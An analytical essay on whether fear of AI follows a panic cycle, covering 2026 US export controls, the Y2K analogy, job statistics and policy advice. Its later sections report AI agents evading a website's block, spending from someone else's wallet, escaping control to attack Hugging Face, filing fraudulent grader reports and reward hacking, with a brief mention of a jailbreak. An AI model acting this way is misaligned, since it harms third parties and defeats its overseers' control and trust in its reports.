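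Export controls normally stop strategic goods and technology from reaching foreigners. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, described this use of them as "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The administration said it imposed the controls because Anthropic had behaved badly. An official quoted by Lawrence (2026) in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's response to concerns about weaknesses in Fable 5.

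The newsletter Transformer was less sure of the motive. Its article *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the trigger was apparently an Amazon report of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. The government hadn't applied any formal test or agreed threshold. It was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI, so Transformer thought it was hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. If they wanted to hurt Anthropic, the export controls are very weak evidence of fear of AI.

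The administration's treatment of OpenAI suggests that it wasn't acting only out of a grudge against Anthropic, because OpenAI had much better relations with the White House and still had to wait for a broad launch. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, because the government had asked it to. Stratfor, a firm that analyses geopolitics, reported that OpenAI didn't want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The administration gave OpenAI permission for a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report.

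Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a centre-left think tank, set out this sequence in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argued that the individual steps amounted to a licence in practice, since no company could ignore a "voluntary" request after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Conner is a critic of the administration, but he conceded that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. He also pointed out that the regulations in Biden's order were small by comparison. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but didn't publish it. On 13 October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, that it was still secret, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

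In February the same administration had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times and doesn't mention risk. Less than four months later it was deciding when companies could release their best models. Summit declarations are evidently a poor guide to what governments will do at home. That should make us more careful about Paris, where the evidence for deflation came largely from a speech and a statement.

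### Fear, incidents or security

Policy activity came back after Paris, but the panic cycle is about fear, and governments can restrict a technology for other reasons.

Public fear seems to have had little direct effect on the federal measures of 2026. Officials responding to it would probably have addressed the fears people reported to pollsters, such as lost jobs, deepfakes or AI that ends humanity. The June order deals almost entirely with hacking. Trump mentioned criminals who use AI agents to break into computers, but said nothing about agents that escape their owners' control. The worst alarm in the press, about rogue agents, seems to have come in September, after the order, the export controls and the completion of the framework.

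No disaster had occurred either. Officials were frightened by what Mythos could do, and the June jailbreak mattered because it might have let someone else do the same. This is better described as a response to a demonstrated capability than to an incident. The main aim was security, though commercial interests weighed against it. Trump withdrew the May draft over competition with China, then signed the June version only a few weeks later over attacks on American computers.

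The state laws have a different origin. SB 53 came out of work that Newsom commissioned after his veto, and its definition of catastrophic risk includes loss of control. No particular accident preceded it. Campaigners and lawmakers worried about advanced AI had kept working on the subject, and the law is the clearest case of AI safety concern producing a restriction. Incidents may matter more in the next round of legislation. When Conner asked Congress to act, he cited a series of cases in which AI models hacked systems without permission. Two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, were early attempts to deal with some of these problems, but neither had become law when he wrote.

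A defender of the panic cycle might accept all this and say that the events of June 2026 don't count against it, because the model is about exaggerated fear and a government that reacts to a powerful hacking tool isn't panicking. Peters and Hogwood made a similar allowance for wars. The exemption is reasonable, but it has to apply to the removal of restrictions as well as their return. If security policy explains why restrictions came back, then an election and competition with China could just as well explain why they went away, and Paris is no longer evidence that fear had deflated.

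The second reading was also less successful than it might seem. Elections can't explain Washington's change of course, because the same president was in office throughout. Competition with China was as intense in June 2026 as in February 2025, and had just stopped the May draft. The models, however, had changed. A reading that explains the quiet by politics and its end by technology can fit almost any sequence of events, unless its supporters say beforehand which kinds of event will matter more. It did have a narrower success, in that it gave no reason to expect worry to keep falling or the states to stop legislating, and neither happened.

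### Scoring claim 4

The marks for claim 4 depend on both the number of new restrictions and the level of worry. They leave out repeals, so Trump's revocation of Biden's order doesn't count as a fall.

For AI in general, the prediction that governments would move on fails as of February 2025, despite the mood in Paris. Stanford University's AI Index counted 131 new state laws on AI in 2024, up from 49 in 2023. Some of these laws only set up committees or funded research, but restrictions are unlikely to have fallen while the total more than doubled.

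Restrictions aimed at the most advanced models are so rare that one more or less can change the result. In the year before Paris there was one at the federal level, a rule from Biden's last week in office that limited exports of the best AI chips and models. Trump's officials dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The previous year also had one, Biden's 2023 order, and the tie leaves the claim open. A critic could fairly leave out the export rule on the grounds that it was about China. The count would then fall from one to zero, and since worry about extinction had fallen by more than the five points required at that date, the claim would pass.

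The mark for December 2026 is stricter, because worry must be at least ten points below its main peak instead of five. Worry is back at about that peak, so the claim can't pass however one counts restrictions. If only two state laws in 2025 and one set of export controls in 2026 count, restrictions would have halved without a fall in worry, and the claim would fail. It would also fail if OpenAI's delayed launch and the secret framework were counted too, because 2026 would then be a record year for restrictions. The claim would stay open only if the two years nearly tied.

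| Restrictions on | February 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in general | Fail: far more state laws in 2024 than in 2023 | Can't pass, because worry is level with the main peak; open or fail, depending on the number of new laws in 2026 |
| The most advanced models, in the United States | Open: one new restriction in each year (a pass without the chip rule) | Fail on most counts: worry is back, and so are the restrictions |

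Peters and Hogwood found that governments often stay busier after a peak than they were before it, so the return of legislation is consistent with their finding. It is a bigger problem for the idea that lawmakers calm down when the public does, since the public hadn't calmed down either.

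## What a fall in concern would show about the danger

Worry about AI hadn't faded by December 2026, but it may do so later. Many people would then conclude that AI had never been very dangerous. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. People feared earlier technologies, and those fears faded.
2. The fears faded because they were unfounded.
3. Fear of AI is a fear of the same kind.
4. So fear of AI will fade too, and it is unfounded.
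5. So lawmakers should wait until it has faded before they make new rules.

Grady and Castro come close to this argument but hedge it. They write that many people in the past had legitimate concerns, and they say only that "many" fears never came true. James Lewis makes the argument more strongly in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong".

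One of Lewis's examples is doubtful. He says a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people was wrong, because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths countries officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated that about 15 million more people than usual died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The warning was much closer to the truth than Lewis suggests, and a government that had acted on it would have been better prepared.

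Human extinction could also never appear on a list like his of fears that came true, because nobody would be left to add it, so we can learn very little from its absence.

### Five reasons a fear can fade

The weakest step is the claim that fears faded because they were unfounded, which is only one of at least five reasons a fear can fade.

| Why the fear faded | What we would expect to see | What follows about the danger |
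|---|---|---|
| It was false | People who take no precautions come to no harm, even as use grows | There was little or none |
| People adapted | Newcomers come to more harm than experienced users | It was real, but people learned to avoid it |
| Precautions worked | Harm continues, or returns, wherever the precautions are missing | It was real and could come back |
| People tired of the subject | Coverage shrinks although no bigger story has broken, and people still say they are worried when asked | Nothing |
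| Other news displaced it | Coverage drops when a bigger story breaks and recovers when that story ends | Nothing |

Victorian doctors thought that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad. Trains became faster and far more crowded, and nobody did much to protect passengers' brains, yet no wave of madness came, which showed that the fear was false.

In 1889 a lineman named John Feeks died on an overhead electric wire in front of a Manhattan crowd, and New York made companies take such wires down and bury them. New Yorkers stopped worrying about overhead wires once they were gone, but touching a live wire can still kill someone.

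Grady and Castro concede that society and markets "often adapted to mitigate risks." This concession matters more than they suggest, because it means that some past fears faded after people had dealt with a real problem. For example, they accept that Sousa's essay against recorded music also made a legitimate complaint about machines copying composers' work without payment. In 1909 Congress gave composers a royalty on recordings, which left them with less to complain about.

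Henwood, who worked at New Zealand's privacy regulator, made a similar argument about privacy. He wrote that warnings help to form laws and norms, and that they belong in any risk assessment, where people list severe risks even if they don't expect them to happen. He gave the example of two security researchers who remotely hacked a Jeep in 2015, and described the hack as a provocative response to years of unheeded warnings. The manufacturer then recalled 1.4 million vehicles, so if drivers no longer worry about that flaw, it's partly because the researchers raised the alarm.

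Several causes can also combine to lower concern, as they probably did when protests stopped some of the early RFID trials. Surveys can't show whether a fear was false or precautions worked, since people would feel equally calm either way. To find out, we need to look at the harm itself, preferably in places that took no precautions.

Fading alone is therefore weak evidence of safety. As an invented example, suppose half of all fears about technology are unfounded and 95% of those fade within 40 years, while 80% of the well-founded fears also fade, for the other four reasons. Learning only that a fear had faded should then raise the probability that it was unfounded from 50% to about 54%.

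### The Year 2000 bug

The best-known dispute of this kind is about the Year 2000 bug. Many computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they would have read "00" as 1900. Some people expected power cuts, bank failures and plane crashes. Programmers spent years correcting the code, which is usually estimated to have cost several hundred billion dollars worldwide, and very little went wrong. Many of the programmers believe their work prevented the problems, though many people now remember the episode as a false alarm.

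Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia prepared much less than the United States and Britain did, yet also had few serious failures. The comparison is relevant because, if only the repairs had prevented disaster, the countries that prepared less should have suffered one. But it is weakened by other differences, since Russia depended less on computers and countries that started late could buy software that its makers had already corrected.

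The programmers have good evidence that the millennium bug was real. They could set a computer's clock forward and watch what broke, and some systems did fail when the year 2000 arrived. A computer in a Sheffield hospital laboratory miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The false-alarm story is therefore wrong about the bug, even if planes probably wouldn't have fallen from the sky, and nobody knows how much damage the repairs prevented.

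By late 1999 many governments were fairly confident that the Y2K bug would not cause a disaster, because they had a known fix and had mostly finished applying it. Anyone who doubted them could inspect the repairs. AI has no equivalent fix yet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there is no known "silver-bullet solution" for AI models that ignore instructions or take unauthorised actions. If concern about AI falls before somebody finds one, the fall won't have the same justification.

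### Whether fear of AI is the same kind of fear

When people feared trains and electricity, they mostly feared madness, electrocution and fire. It's hard to find anyone who had a serious argument that trains would wipe out humanity, though the investor Sarah Guo has said that people once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

A closer match is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had studied the question and were confident there was no danger. Experts have given no such reassurance about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a Senate subcommittee that they were committed to preventing AI from one day escaping human control. They may be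 mistaken or may want to sound important, but they run companies that build AI, so their concern didn't come from an outsider's misunderstanding of the technology.

Lewis makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He adds that governments reduced the danger by dismantling many of them, which was a precaution. Public fear of nuclear war also fell after the Cold War, although roughly 12,000 warheads remain. The record of past fears is reassuring if AI resembles jazz records and dime novels, but not if it resembles nuclear weapons. Nobody can tell which it resembles by counting old panics, because that depends on what AI systems can do.

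Even people who expect the fears to prove wrong don't all see AI as an ordinary case. Higgins thinks the economy will adapt to AI as it did to earlier inventions, but also calls it "a technological development unlike any that have come before".

Lasting worry about AI doesn't show that AI is dangerous either, just as lasting worry about genetically modified food doesn't show that the food is harmful.

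### What happened to the fears of 2023

Claim 5, the one about the danger itself, is that most of the harms feared in 2023 don't happen on the scale people warned of.

Jobs have the best statistics. Grady and Castro called fears of "imminent mass unemployment" hyperbolic, and they were right. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, compared with 3.4% just before Grady and Castro published. The rate somewhat understates the weakness of the economy, because the labour force shrank by a million in a year and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed, but this is still far from mass unemployment.

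Office workers have fared worse. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research groups, that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if its pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Employers have mostly held back on hiring rather than laid workers off.

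The estimated size of the gap depends on the trend used. The 1.5 million figure comes from extending growth between 2005 and 2019, a period that includes a deep recession. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* used a somewhat different group of sectors, extended their 2015–2019 growth of 1.9% a year, and found a gap twice as large. It is also unclear how much of either gap AI caused. The researchers who estimated the lower figure caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

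Comparing workers by their exposure to AI gives stronger evidence. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the most exposed degrees. AEI, a free-market think tank, calls the decline in employment among 20-to-24-year-olds in exposed roles modest, and notes that older workers in the same roles have mostly kept their jobs. AI is probably making it harder for some young people to start a career. But interest rates and overhiring also hit technology companies hard, and many of these young people would have worked there, so even this comparison doesn't isolate AI's effect.

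Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) adds that the most threatened jobs are a small share of the total, and that large sectors have shrunk before without weakening the whole labour market. Larger losses may still come. Jassem (2026), in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, describes Anthropic's scenarios for four years ahead, which nobody can check until about 2030.

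Disinformation is harder to judge. In 2023 Gordon Crovitz, who co-founded a company that rates news sites, said that ChatGPT would be like having "A.I. agents contributing to disinformation". Grady and Castro replied that people might misuse the tool, but AI agents would not themselves produce disinformation. That was a reasonable description of chatbots at the time, but it looks less accurate now. According to Forlini, on 6 October 2026 an AI model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found. The model produced false information, but not the large-scale propaganda that Crovitz had in mind. There is no official count to show whether AI has produced propaganda on that scale.

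Grady and Castro also compared a news report linking a man's suicide to a chatbot with the old claims that novels drove people to kill themselves. That comparison is less convincing now. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes a long exchange that led one user into delusions. Unlike a novel, a chatbot can reply to a troubled person and agree with whatever they say. But one conversation can't show how common this is, or how many of the people affected would have become ill anyway.

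| Feared harm | Position in December 2026 | Arrived on the scale of the warnings? |
|---|---|---|
| Job destruction | Unemployment is low, but white-collar hiring is weak | No |
| Declining human intelligence | Test scores in many rich countries were already falling before ChatGPT | No finding against AI |
| Loss of privacy | Facial recognition has cost some people their anonymity, but it predates generative AI | Disputed |
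| Algorithmic manipulation | There are worrying individual cases, but no reliable count | Disputed |
| The end of humanity | It hasn't happened | No |

Claim 5 passes at both reading dates, because any harm that hadn't arrived by December 2026 also hadn't arrived by February 2025. Counting both disputed harms would bring the total to two, which still passes.

This result is only weak evidence about the worst fear on the list, that AI will end humanity. Someone who in May 2023 saw a 10% chance of that happening within 20 years, spread evenly over the period, expected only about a 1.8% chance of it by December 2026. If humanity survives those 43 months, that person should lower their estimate for the whole 20 years from 10% to about 8.4%. Someone who had expected AI to end humanity by 2025 should change their mind much more.

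### What the agent incidents add

Grady and Castro treated loss of control over AI as fantasy. They wrote that language models merely "parrot" their data, and that a comparison between AI and nuclear war would not prove valid, "at least not anytime soon". The catastrophe hasn't happened, but by October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases in which its models did things that nobody had authorised.

In one case, a government website refused a model's request for data. The model found a way round the block and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed records, although its written reasoning included several questions about whether this was ethical. In another, on 26 June, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made a payment from it on the grounds that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered this in September. The most serious case came in July, when models that OpenAI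 was testing escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

These cases weaken the claim that loss of control is imaginary, because the models got past barriers people had set up and their developer often didn't notice for months. They don't show that AI could take over the world. In the hospital and wallet cases, the models seem to have been much too persistent in pursuing tasks people had given them, and the damage was small.

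Weiss-Blatt objected that the researchers in the blackmail experiment had pushed the model into it. That objection has less force against *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, because METR left out evaluations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But METR relied mostly on public reports, and it says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

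The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested that the attack on Hugging Face stemmed from how models are trained. During training, an automated grader scores a model's work. If the model cheats and the grader doesn't detect it, the model still gets its reward and becomes more likely to cheat again. If Bengio is right, better graders would help. OpenAI says it has improved its grading, extended its monitoring and cut models off from the live internet during training and testing. If there are fewer incidents in 2027, people will therefore argue over the reason, just as they still argue over the Year 2000 bug.

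### The advice to wait

Grady and Castro advise lawmakers to hold off on new rules until the last stage, but people can recognise that stage only afterwards, if at all, so lawmakers can't tell when to stop waiting. The advice also makes the timing of new rules depend on the public's mood instead of the danger. Lawmakers would wait for ever if people stayed afraid of something harmless. If people got used to something harmful, as they did to leaded petrol, the advice would allow new rules only when hardly anyone was asking for them.

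Whether waiting makes sense depends largely on whether the harm can be undone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule would cost $2 billion a year in lost benefits, or $10 billion over five years, and would halve a 10% chance of some harm in that time. If the harm could be repaired for $30 billion, the rule would save $1.5 billion on average, so it would be better to wait and repair any damage. If the harm were permanent and equivalent to a $500 billion loss, the rule would save $25 billion on average, so it would be better to adopt it now.

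But a bad rule can do permanent damage too. If this one also drove an industry abroad for good, costing another $20 billion, the total would be $30 billion and waiting would be better again. Higgins similarly warns that if the United States holds back AI to protect jobs, it may lose its lead across the whole economy. He recalls that foreign carmakers' share of the American market rose from 21.2% to 26.1% between 1979 and 1980, and he blames Detroit's slowness to automate, though he also mentions a recession and the foreign cars' better fuel economy. Lewis thinks that rules based on exaggerated fear would hurt poorer people most. Nuclear power is probably a better example than either gives. Fear and strict regulation slowed reactor construction, and countries burned coal instead, which has killed far more people than nuclear power has.

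Extinction would outweigh any of these harms, even at a low probability. Critics reasonably distrust this argument, because it could justify almost any rule against almost any imagined disaster. The argument needs some evidence that the probability isn't negligible. The agent incidents provide a little, and so does the fear of extinction among many people building AI.

Grady and Castro are open to some new laws, provided that the laws target "actual harms, not imaginary ones". They name cybersecurity threats, deepfakes and intellectual property as real concerns, so they could consistently accept some of the measures that governments have passed since. The distinction works well for harms that start small and repeat, since lawmakers can learn from the early cases, but it fails for a harm that is irreversible the first time, because lawmakers would act only after it had happened.

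Reporting rules avoid part of this problem. Unauthorised access to a computer system is already a harm, and may be an early sign of a worse one. Yet Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover OpenAI's incidents. He wants lawmakers to expand them, because companies can stop voluntary disclosures at any time. A duty to report would burden companies much less than a ban on training or releasing models, and would show whether such incidents were becoming rarer. Lawmakers worried about lasting damage could make the duty expire unless they voted to renew it.
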